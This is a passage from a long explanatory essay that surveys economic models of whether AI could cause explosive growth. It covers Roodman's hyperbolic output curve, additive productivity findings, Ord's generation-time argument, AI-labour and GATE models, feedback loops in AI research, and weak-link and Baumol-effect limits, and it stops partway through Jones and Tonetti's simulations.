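Roodman fitted his curve to output instead of population because he considered output a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400. On a graph with logarithmic scales for both output and the time left until the curve reaches infinity, the points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions become what Roodman calls "gentle ripples". Extending the line gives output of $500 trillion in 2037, ten times the 2007 level, and $30.7 quadrillion at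 the start of 2046.

A war or plague that halves output also delays later growth. An ordinary curve leaves out this delay because it treats such disasters as temporary deviations from a fixed path. Roodman therefore adapted a type of mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. In his model, growth at each moment depends on the current level of output plus a random shock, and the shock changes the level from which later growth starts. He hoped that this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

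He then ran 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and they vary enormously. In a smaller batch of 20, output exploded before 3000 BCE in one history and had not done so by 5000 CE in others. The actual series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles, so it is a fairly typical outcome of the fitted model. The median simulated explosion came in 1527.

Starting the simulations from actual output in 2019 moves the median year in which output becomes infinite to 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. These figures do not include the chance that the model is wrong.

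Roodman tested for that by fitting the model only to data before a given date and simulating forward to the next data point. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. If the model were right, the percentiles for the 14 dates he tested would be spread evenly and independent of one another. Three very high percentiles in a row suggest that industrialisation was a break with earlier growth. The four percentiles since 1990 are all low, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than in the simulations.

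Roodman's value for *b*, about 0.55, gives an estimate of this recent gap. With 28 years left until 2047, the hyperbolic equation gives growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, for 2019, and the rate should be rising. Official growth is about half that. If the calculation starts from today's actual 3% instead, the same *b* puts infinity about 60 years away, in the late 2080s. This leaves out random shocks, but it shows how much the date depends on growth returning to the old curve.

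Roodman sees the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important at high speed, not as a literal prediction. One candidate is delay. In his equations, each invention spreads around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. With delays, the model produces very large numbers but no infinity. Another candidate is natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, output in one simulation shot up and then collapsed.

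Roodman concludes that the human trajectory is unstable and that the range of plausible futures is wide. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047.

### Garfinkel's objections and Roodman's reply

Garfinkel's doubts about ancient data apply to Roodman's curve as much as to Hanson's. He also finds it unlikely that one variable, random noise and a few fixed constants could describe ten thousand years of very different economies. He thinks each era may have had its own irregular growth below a rough upper limit. He cites archaeological evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, which looks more like a series of breaks than a smooth curve. He also argues that Kremer's main regressions show only that population growth rose over time, which nobody disputed.

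Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether *b* equals 1, as in Kremer's model. A *b* of 0.55 also makes growth accelerate to infinity, so rejecting a value of 1 does not rule out such growth. His reply seems right, but it does not address the problem of the data.

His second point was that a test of fit has to specify what the errors should look like, because any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. For example, a curve that flattens in 1950 while population continues to rise will be too low year after year, which shows that the curve is wrong. Kremer did check whether his errors behaved like independent noise, and Roodman thought Garfinkel had been too harsh on Kremer. But Roodman's own model does badly by this standard, since its results are too low throughout early industrialisation and too high since 1990.

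Roodman conceded much of the rest. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all over, and admitted that the data may be too poor for elaborate statistics to add much to verbal argument. But he did not think episodic acceleration made explosive growth unlikely, since Hanson's growth modes also lead to an extremely fast next period.

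He added that even a small probability on the hyperbolic model should raise one's estimate of extreme outcomes, since the model makes the average future output infinite. That average is a poor guide because it comes from the part of the curve that Roodman himself does not believe, and it does not make a small chance of very fast growth any larger.

### Productivity that grows by equal steps

Recent data give a more direct reason for doubt. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital, grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage each year. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that it instead grows by a roughly fixed amount each year.

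On a scale where US productivity was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled. If it kept rising by the same amount each year, growth would fall to about 0.5% by 2100. In the hyperbolic equation, equal yearly increases correspond to a *b* of −1, which means that the growth rate falls as productivity rises.

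Jones and colleagues tested how well the two patterns forecast ten years ahead, using US data from 1890 to 2022 without the war years 1942 to 1946. They started with a 90% probability on exponential growth. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960, but by the end of the sample the additive model had nearly all the weight. Its average squared forecast error was less than half that of the exponential model. The additive model also did better in 22 of 23 countries. The exception is Ireland in the paper's text but Greece in its table of errors. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose in a nearly straight line even during their economic miracles. The result for China was ambiguous.

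The test compares only two models, and the economists acknowledge they could not rule out a slight upward bend. But a hyperbola starting from the same growth rate rises faster than an exponential curve, so it would have overshot postwar productivity by even more.

Even when productivity growth is additive, output per worker rises by larger amounts each year, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. Its percentage growth rate still falls. World output has kept growing at about 3% partly because population has grown and poorer countries have grown rapidly by adopting existing technology.

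The finding is also consistent with a long-run acceleration. The amount added to US productivity each year more than tripled around 1930, after industry had adopted electricity on a large scale. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) traces British income per head further back and finds earlier breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. Nearly all the acceleration comes from these few breaks, and growth between them is linear.

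AI might cause another break, and neither model could have predicted the one around 1930. But a break of the same proportion today would raise US productivity growth from about 0.8% a year to about 3%, far short of explosive growth. The additive model therefore doesn't support a smooth curve toward 2047, and a sudden jump to 30% growth would require a much larger break than the last one. The model can't be used to predict how productivity would respond if machines multiplied the number of researchers, because nothing like that happened during the period it covers.

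### Accelerating growth that never reaches infinity

Von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman all used equations in which any acceleration leads to infinity. Ord shows that this follows from the form they chose. He writes about AI systems that improve their successors, but the mathematics also applies to output.

Suppose that output grows at a speed *f*(*Y*), which can be any positive function of its level. A small increase d*Y* takes a time of d*Y*/*f*(*Y*), so the total time to infinity is

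*t*\* = ∫ d*Y* / *f*(*Y*),

added up from today's output to infinity. If the total is finite, growth reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord calls this singular growth. With *f*(*Y*) = *aY*^(1+*b*) and a positive *b*, the integral gives 1/(*bg*<sub>0</sub>), the same end date as before.

The total is infinite for *f*(*Y*) = *Y* log *Y*. The growth rate is then log *Y*, which rises forever, but only by a fixed amount each time output grows tenfold. Output eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if each researcher's contribution increases with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another.

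In a continuous equation, this intermediate type of growth occurs only if *f* falls within a narrow range. It becomes the normal case once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite.

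The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI researchers run on computers and work to make them faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If designing and producing a new generation of computers always takes at least three months, speed still doubles three times in the first three and a half years, but then it doubles every three months. After four years it is 32 times its starting speed instead of infinite, and it continues to grow 16-fold a year.

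The minimum generation time prevents speed from reaching infinity in finite time, even if each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last. If successive generations multiplied speed by 2, then 4, then 16, growth would keep accelerating and the doubling time would shrink toward zero, but speed would still be finite at every date. Singular growth requires generation times that shrink toward zero quickly enough to have a finite sum.

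Ord thinks this very unlikely. Some improvements to AI software take seconds, but training a better model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The quick improvements would probably run out if the slow ones did not keep up. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over research, settle at a much faster exponential rate once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. A minimum generation length seems even harder to avoid for the whole economy, since new machines and buildings take time to make.

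Ord's analysis also implies that historical data alone cannot show whether output would reach infinity by a finite date, because that depends on how growth responds at levels of output far beyond any in the data. If growth is 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it is clearly accelerating, but output would never reach infinity if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month.

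## Growth models in which AI replaces labour

Growth models calculate the growth rate from how an economy produces and invests, so economists can apply them to conditions for which there is no historical data. In standard models, growth of 30% a year or more becomes possible once AI can do human work, because investment can then add workers as well as machines. The growth rate depends heavily on what an AI worker costs, and whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder.

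### Labour that investment can buy

Most of these models start from a production function, an equation that links output to inputs. The most common one is

*Y* = *A* *K*^*α* *L*^(1−*α*),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is total factor productivity. The weight *α* measures how strongly output responds to capital. If *α* is 0.35, doubling capital alone raises output by 27%, while doubling capital and labour together doubles it.

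Suppose capital is worth three years of output, people save and invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Investment then adds 0.25/3, or 8.3%, to the capital stock each year, and wear removes 5%. Capital therefore grows by about 3.3% a year, and so does output if it grows in step with capital.

Output can grow as fast as capital only if the workforce or productivity also grows. If both are fixed, 3.3% more capital raises output by only 1.2%. Each year's investment then shrinks relative to existing capital, and growth eventually stops. In the long run, the growth rate in this model equals population growth plus productivity growth divided by 0.65. For example, 1% population growth and 1.3% productivity growth give 1% + 2% = 3%. Saving more makes people richer but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

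AI that can do human work makes labour accumulable. Let effective labour be the number of human workers plus the number that the AI systems could replace, and suppose it rises tenfold for each unit of capital. Output per unit of capital rises by a factor of 10^0.65, or about 4.5, and growth becomes

0.25 × 4.47/3 − 0.05 ≈ 32%.

This is a continuous rate, so output rises 38% over a full year. Growth stays that fast as long as the AI workforce expands along with the capital, even if people save no more than before and nobody invents anything else. But the calculation leaves out the cost of the AI workers.

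### The price of an AI worker

If the same savings must pay for both AI workers and ordinary capital, each gets less investment. Growth is fastest when investment is split in proportion to the weights in the production function, with 65% going to AI workers and 35% to other capital, assuming that both wear out at 5% a year. The last column of the table gives the cost of enough AI to replace one human worker, as a share of a worker's current annual output.

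| Rise in effective labour per unit of capital | Growth if AI workers are free | Growth if investment pays for them | Cost of an AI worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 32% | 8% | 56% |
| 50-fold | 101% | 32% | 11% |
| 100-fold | 161% | 53% | 5.6% |

In the tenfold case, paying for the AI workers cuts growth from 32% to 8%. Getting back to 32% takes a fiftyfold rise, which requires AI workers that each cost about a ninth of a worker's yearly output.

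Erdil and Besiroglu did a similar calculation with US figures and a labour weight of 0.7. They found that growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

*s*^(10/7) × $150,000,

where *s* is the share of output that people save. To estimate the cost, they took a best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 a year when they wrote, so matching one brain would take about $15,000 of hardware. At that price, saving 20% of output is enough, which is an ordinary rate for a Western country and well below East Asian rates.

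If each AI worker cost $50,000 instead of $15,000, people would have to save 46% of output for 30% growth, and at $150,000 they would have to save all of it. A tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computation would therefore rule out 30% growth in this version of the model, unless hardware became cheaper. The $15,000 figure also assumes software as efficient as the brain and excludes a robot body for work such as laying pipes. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu hold hardware prices constant, which is cautious given how fast those prices have fallen.

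Depreciation and investment delays matter more at high growth rates than at 3%. The formula assumes that AI hardware loses much less than 30% of its value each year. If it loses 20% instead of 5%, growth in the fiftyfold case falls from 32% to about 23%. Erdil and Besiroglu report that delays of a few years between paying for AI workers and using them reduce growth only slightly. In the worked example, however, a two-year delay on all investment would cut growth from 32% to about 20%.

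### When growth accelerates

The models so far hold productivity constant, and growth in them is fast but steady. Acceleration comes from adding research to the models. If some output is spent on research as well as on machines and AI workers, a larger economy makes discoveries faster, but new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Economists summarise this difficulty with a return to research, *r*, the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, taken from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%.

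Let *β* be the combined weight of all the inputs that output can enlarge. If output grows by 1% and people reinvest a constant share of it, those inputs eventually grow by 1% and raise output by *β*%. Research effort also grows by 1% and raises productivity by *r*%. Growth therefore accelerates if

*β* + *r* > 1.

When humans supply the labour, only capital counts towards *β*, and the sum is 0.35 + 0.32 = 0.67. Each round of growth then leads to a smaller one, and the economy needs a growing population to keep growing. With full automation, *β* is 1 and the sum rises to 1.32, so growth follows the kind of hyperbolic curve that Roodman fitted to history.

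This is Erdil and Besiroglu's answer to the objection that research keeps getting harder. Harder research lowers *r*, but when *β* is 1, any positive *r* is enough for growth to accelerate. The answer is convincing within the model, although a very small *r* would make the acceleration too slow to notice. Machines might not need to do every task. With *r* at 0.32, the sum passes 1 once they have taken over slightly more than half of labour's weight, provided the remaining tasks do not gain weight as the automated ones become cheap.

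By the same condition, if *r* is 0.32, growth accelerates as long as land and other inputs that investment cannot increase have a combined weight below 0.32. Hanson's machine-intelligence model gave such inputs a combined weight of 0.23. It produced only 4.3% growth when computer prices stopped falling, because its productivity rose at a fixed rate regardless of how much the economy expanded. If research expanded with output, growth would accelerate with the same weights.

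Without research, land slows growth gradually. If land has a weight of 0.1, growth that starts at 32% falls to 25% once the capital stock has grown tenfold and to 14% once it has grown a thousandfold. Erdil and Besiroglu do not consider fixed inputs a decisive objection, but their production function lets land use per unit of output fall without limit. If each unit of output requires some minimum amount of land, land would constrain growth much more abruptly.

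### How likely Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu think it is

Davidson used Kremer's feedback loop, in which more people produce more ideas and the resulting output supports more people, to explain both why growth accelerated before 1900 and why it has been steady since. In this account, growth stopped accelerating once higher output no longer enlarged the workforce, because the returns to capital and technology alone were too weak. AI workers would restore the loop, since higher output could be used to build more of them.

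He gave two further arguments. The first is that models economists built for the recent period of steady growth also produce explosive growth if capital can replace labour well enough. The second, which doesn't rely on any of these models, is that growth has sped up greatly in the past, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase. This second argument justifies giving another increase some probability but doesn't help estimate how much.

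Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson reviewed take population from outside forecasts and assume that technology improves at a constant exponential rate. These assumptions rule out explosive growth whatever machines become able to do, so the projections are not independent evidence against it.

He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the probability at 30% if AI becomes sufficiently advanced. He also found stagnation highly plausible. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years, while income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate. If AI does not replace researchers and population growth slows, the theory implies that the economy will grow more slowly than it does today.

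Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance that widespread automation and then explosive growth will both happen this century. Their estimate is higher than Davidson's, even though his assumes that the AI is developed and theirs does not. They identify three drivers of growth. The first is the acceleration from additional research. The second is rapid growth of the AI workforce, which doesn't require technological progress to accelerate. The third is a burst of automation that raises the level of output in a short time. For example, if automation made the economy ten times larger, growth would average 33% a year over eight years but only 8% over thirty.

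Erdil and Besiroglu weighed these arguments against nine objections, including lasting worldwide regulation, and found none that ruled out explosive growth. But the probability they give is a judgement and isn't calculated from the review's equations. They also acknowledge that they apply the models far beyond the conditions in which the models have been tested. Their theory explains the past reasonably well, including why growth has not accelerated since population growth slowed. Yet some economists think institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of people with ideas. If they are right, enlarging the workforce might raise growth less than the theory implies.

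### GATE: from computing power to output

The models above assume that capable AI exists. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, also models how spending on AI produces it. The simulation has three linked parts:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Using more compute to train AI raises the share of work tasks it can do. Using more compute to run it increases the number of digital workers.
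3. Digital workers, people, capital and natural resources produce output, and part of the output goes back into AI.

*GATE* (2025) simulates an economy in which a single planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time. The model includes diminishing returns to research and extra costs for expanding capital quickly. It leaves out progress in technologies unrelated to AI, which would add to growth, and shortages of training data, which would reduce it.

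Epoch AI projected that growth during the period of automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6–60% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that with the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do roughly 50–70%. They also added three frictions: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. With these frictions, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

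These figures surprised Potlogea and Ho because tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task's output can replace another's, is about 0.6 by default. When it is below 1, a shortage of one task's output limits total output. In a standard production function with this value, getting unlimited output from 30% of tasks and moving all workers to the rest multiplies effective labour by at most 2.5. The 20% growth must therefore depend heavily on how quickly automation proceeds, and it would fade if automation stopped at 30%.

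The pace of automation depends in turn on enormous investment. The model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, amounts to $500 billion. The planner invests so much because AI could eventually do the work for which the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Research spillovers and investor uncertainty together reduce the planned investment only to 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between planned and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see obstacles that the model omits. If so, the model's growth figures are also too high, because they depend on the planned investment.

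GATE's default settings also produce 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Growth is this fast partly because software in the model can replace a worker at any task without a robot or other equipment. Epoch AI advises users to read the results as showing how the model's parts interact, not as precise forecasts. GATE is therefore weaker evidence for any date or growth rate than for the claim that growth can accelerate even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

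Calibrated models can give much lower figures. RAND, a US research organisation, simulated the economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that adopting AI agents, which can act on their own, could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. Adding that to current world growth gives about 7% a year, which is higher than the world has sustained in any period on record but far below 30%.

### Several feedback loops at once

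The condition *β* + *r* > 1 treats technology as a single quantity. In practice, better algorithms, better chips and a larger economy can each speed up the others. Each of these feedback loops might be too weak to sustain acceleration alone. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek derived a condition for their combined effect in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026).

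Their method lists every stock that can grow, such as algorithms, computing power and data, and records the links between them in a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which additions to one stock rise when another stock is 1% larger. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, is above 1.

In a simplified case with two stocks, software and hardware, suppose that 1% more of either stock raises new additions to that stock by 0.6% and additions to the other by 0.5%. If only software grew, its growth rate would fall towards zero, because a 1% larger stock would receive only 0.6% more additions per year. But if both stocks are 1% larger, additions to each rise by 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1%, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and the growth rate rises.

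Finding that one loop is weak therefore does not rule out acceleration. Estimating a matrix with many links also takes many measurements, and small errors in several of them can move the total across 1.

### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. From a rough calculation, they conclude that present feedback loops are too weak to sustain such an acceleration, although the loops appear to be strengthening.

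The calculation follows one loop, in which more capable AI improves algorithms and better algorithms make AI more capable. It has three links:

- **Research effort to algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train AI to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
- **Algorithms to capability.** The team measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. Its points are worth 6.5 times the natural logarithm of effective compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
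- **Capability to research effort.** The last link is the increase in effective research effort from one more point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on its size, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

If one more point of capability raises research effort by a fraction *x*, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by the same fraction, which raises capability by 6.5*x* points. The loop sustains itself if 6.5*x* is above 1, so *x* must be more than about 15%.

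Cunningham and colleagues compared that with experience, using two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

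The 9% is probably too high. It relies on staff's own reports of their productivity, and faster engineers do not speed up all research by the same proportion. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point. The fourfold figure also comes from a report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity and capability gains do not match exactly.

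But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, including improvements made after the main stage of training. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% from the staff survey. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than before. The finding that the loop is too weak is a reasonable central estimate, but plausible changes to the inputs can reverse it.

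In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over a period when the link was probably getting stronger, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

The return to research is about 1 in AI, roughly three times the 0.32 for the economy as a whole, so algorithms could start to improve at an accelerating pace well before general technology does. The effect on world output would depend on what the better AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. AI might become extremely good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing faster code, without becoming much better at running a hospital.

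A shortage of compute could also stop the loop. Some improvements in algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory that stopped adding computers might gain little from discovering them. More AI researchers may also need more computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

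Growth in the wider economy could pay for more computers, which would add another loop. For training compute alone to sustain that loop, each point on the index would have to raise output by about 15%, the same threshold as before. At that rate, the 16 points gained since early 2025 would have made the world economy about ten times larger, which is far from what happened. The loop is stronger inside an AI company, where revenue has grown much faster than world output and investors pay for computers in advance.

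### Parameters without good measurements

The least certain number in the AI-research calculation is the effect of AI capability on research effort, though several others are almost as uncertain. Existing surveys estimate how much faster people work with AI than without it, but the model depends on the gain from using a slightly better AI system.

| Quantity | Existing evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
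| Research effort gained from more capable AI | Self-reported gains of 1.4 to 4 times | Surveys do not isolate the effect of each improvement in AI |
| Share of AI laboratories' research spending that goes on running AI | None | Companies do not publish it |
| How well extra researchers can make up for scarce computers | One statistical study | Inconclusive |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year | Few figures for training compute since 2024 |
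| Effect of more capable AI on GDP | A survey of more than 5,000 executives | Nine in ten report no effect on productivity or jobs so far |

AI companies could measure some of these quantities directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

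Experiments like these would be less useful for estimating the return to research, which matters for the whole economy as well as for AI. Economists estimate this return by dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort, a method that is valid only while productivity grows at a roughly constant rate. If machines multiplied research effort a hundredfold in a few years, an estimate made under steady growth might no longer apply.

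## Tasks that stay slow: the weak-link model

Machines could do most of an economy's work far faster and still raise total output only a little if the work that stays slow is essential. A builder whose robots lay bricks in minutes still has to wait for the electrician. Economists would call the electrician's job a weak link, a task that nobody can speed up much and without which the rest of production is worth little. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' growth forecasts and those of AI companies to this idea.

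The weak-link model comes from another 1993 paper by Kremer, who called it the O-ring theory. O-rings are rubber seals, and the ones on the space shuttle Challenger turned brittle during a cold launch in 1986 and leaked. The shuttle exploded, however well its other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI: economic growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on whatever else limits production.

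### Unlimited output on half the tasks

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is 0.5, total output is a weighted harmonic mean of the task outputs:

*Y* = 1 / (*w*<sub>1</sub>/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>/*Y*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Here *Y*<sub>1</sub> is the output of the first task, *w*<sub>1</sub> is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose every task has an output of 1, so the total is also 1. If machines then make output unlimited on half the tasks, the terms for those tasks fall to zero. The terms for the other half still add up to 0.5, so the total only doubles, to 1/0.5 = 2. If machines make output unlimited on 95% of the tasks, the total rises to 1/0.05 = 20.

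Most of that gain comes long before output on the automated tasks becomes unlimited. If machines make 95% of tasks ten times as productive, total output rises 6.9-fold. A hundredfold improvement raises it 16.8-fold, and a thousandfold improvement 19.6-fold. Further progress on those tasks adds almost nothing.

For any elasticity *σ* below 1, unlimited output on some tasks multiplies the total by

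(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)),

where *s* is the share of total cost that those tasks accounted for beforehand.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks unlimited | 95% of tasks unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 8,000 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | about 500 billion times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

At an elasticity of 1, the ceiling disappears, and unlimited output on a single task makes total output unlimited. When the improvement is finite, the total rises more gradually with the elasticity. If half the tasks become a thousand times as productive, the total doubles at an elasticity of 0.5, rises 32-fold at 1 and rises 266-fold at 2. The argument for slow growth therefore depends on evidence that the elasticity is well below 1.

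### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones take up a growing share. Farming and manufacturing have shrunk in this way. When shirts become cheaper, people buy more of them but spend less on them in total. Haircuts take as long as they used to, and barbers' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so haircuts become more expensive relative to shirts.

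This shift in spending, usually called the Baumol effect or cost disease, reduces total growth because each industry contributes its own growth rate times its share of spending. For example, an economy might start out spending half its income on goods and half on services, with an elasticity of 0.5. If goods output grows 30% a year and services output doesn't grow, total output grows 15% a year at first. After nine years, goods output is ten times its starting level, but goods make up only 9% of spending and total growth is below 3%. After eighteen years, goods output is a hundred times its starting level, goods make up 1% of spending, and total growth is 0.3%.

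Computers seem to have followed this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected when the elasticity is below 1. The figures come from official data released in December 2024, so they exclude most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

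### Steady automation, steady growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones build the Baumol effect into a model in which machines gradually take over tasks from people. Each newly automated task raises the share of income that goes to machines, but as machines become plentiful, spending shifts toward the tasks that people still do. They conclude that growth may be constrained more by what is essential and hard to improve than by what the economy does well.

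A simple case shows why a century of automation need not speed up growth. If *β* is the share of tasks that machines do, automation multiplies the effectiveness of labour by

(1 / (1 − *β*))^(1/(1−*σ*)),

because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year and the elasticity is 0.5. Output per worker then grows by about 4% a year, as long as investment in machines keeps up. The rate is the same whether people still do 90% of tasks or 9%. For growth to accelerate, machines have to take over a rising fraction of the tasks that are left. Growth can also explode in the model if AI fully automates both the production of goods and research.

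### Seventy years of American automation

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti used US data to estimate how fast automation has proceeded. They covered private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers, motor vehicles, retail and software.

Productivity and the shares of income going to labour and capital come from official statistics, but nobody publishes the share of tasks that machines do. The estimates of that share come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which was asked to list the tasks essential to each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of about 1.7% of the tasks that humans still did.

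From these numbers, Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. People have hardly improved. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than a graduate was in 1950. Productivity has grown mainly because firms handed more tasks to machines, which then kept getting better. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even with the same improvements to existing machines.

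ChatGPT's estimates are the weakest part of the work. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti reported a gap of at least 5 points across all sectors in their January draft and warned that the numbers would change, which they did by March.

Their elasticity of 0.3 has better support. Most of the studies they cite on how easily capital replaces labour put the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they also include firms' ability to hand more tasks to machines. Still, all this evidence comes from machines that could each do only a few things.

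### Free software and free thinking

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti calculated how much unlimited software would add to US GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so an unlimited supply would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3.

They then supposed that AI does all cognitive work, which they took to be half of all labour and a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited output of that work raises GDP by 19%. An article by Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* also finds a 19% gain when AI replaces half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist, whose author is the journal's managing editor. The formula gives the same result for that case if the elasticity is 0.2. A 19% gain spread over ten years would add 1.8 points a year to growth.

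This calculation probably understates the gain because it holds everything outside cognitive work constant, including the number of people doing physical jobs. If displaced office workers could do those jobs equally well, the physical workforce would double and GDP would rise by 48% instead of 19%, which is still a small gain from unlimited cognitive work.

A bigger problem is that the formula uses today's cost shares. The 2% for software covers what software does now, but software that can drive a truck or control a robot would take over tasks that the calculation counts under other headings. The disagreement is therefore about how many tasks AI can take over, which the 2% figure doesn't measure.

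### An explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti's full simulation includes a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and new ideas allow more automation. It has two main scenarios, which they regard as extremes.

In the first scenario, machines continue to improve as they have in US business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%.

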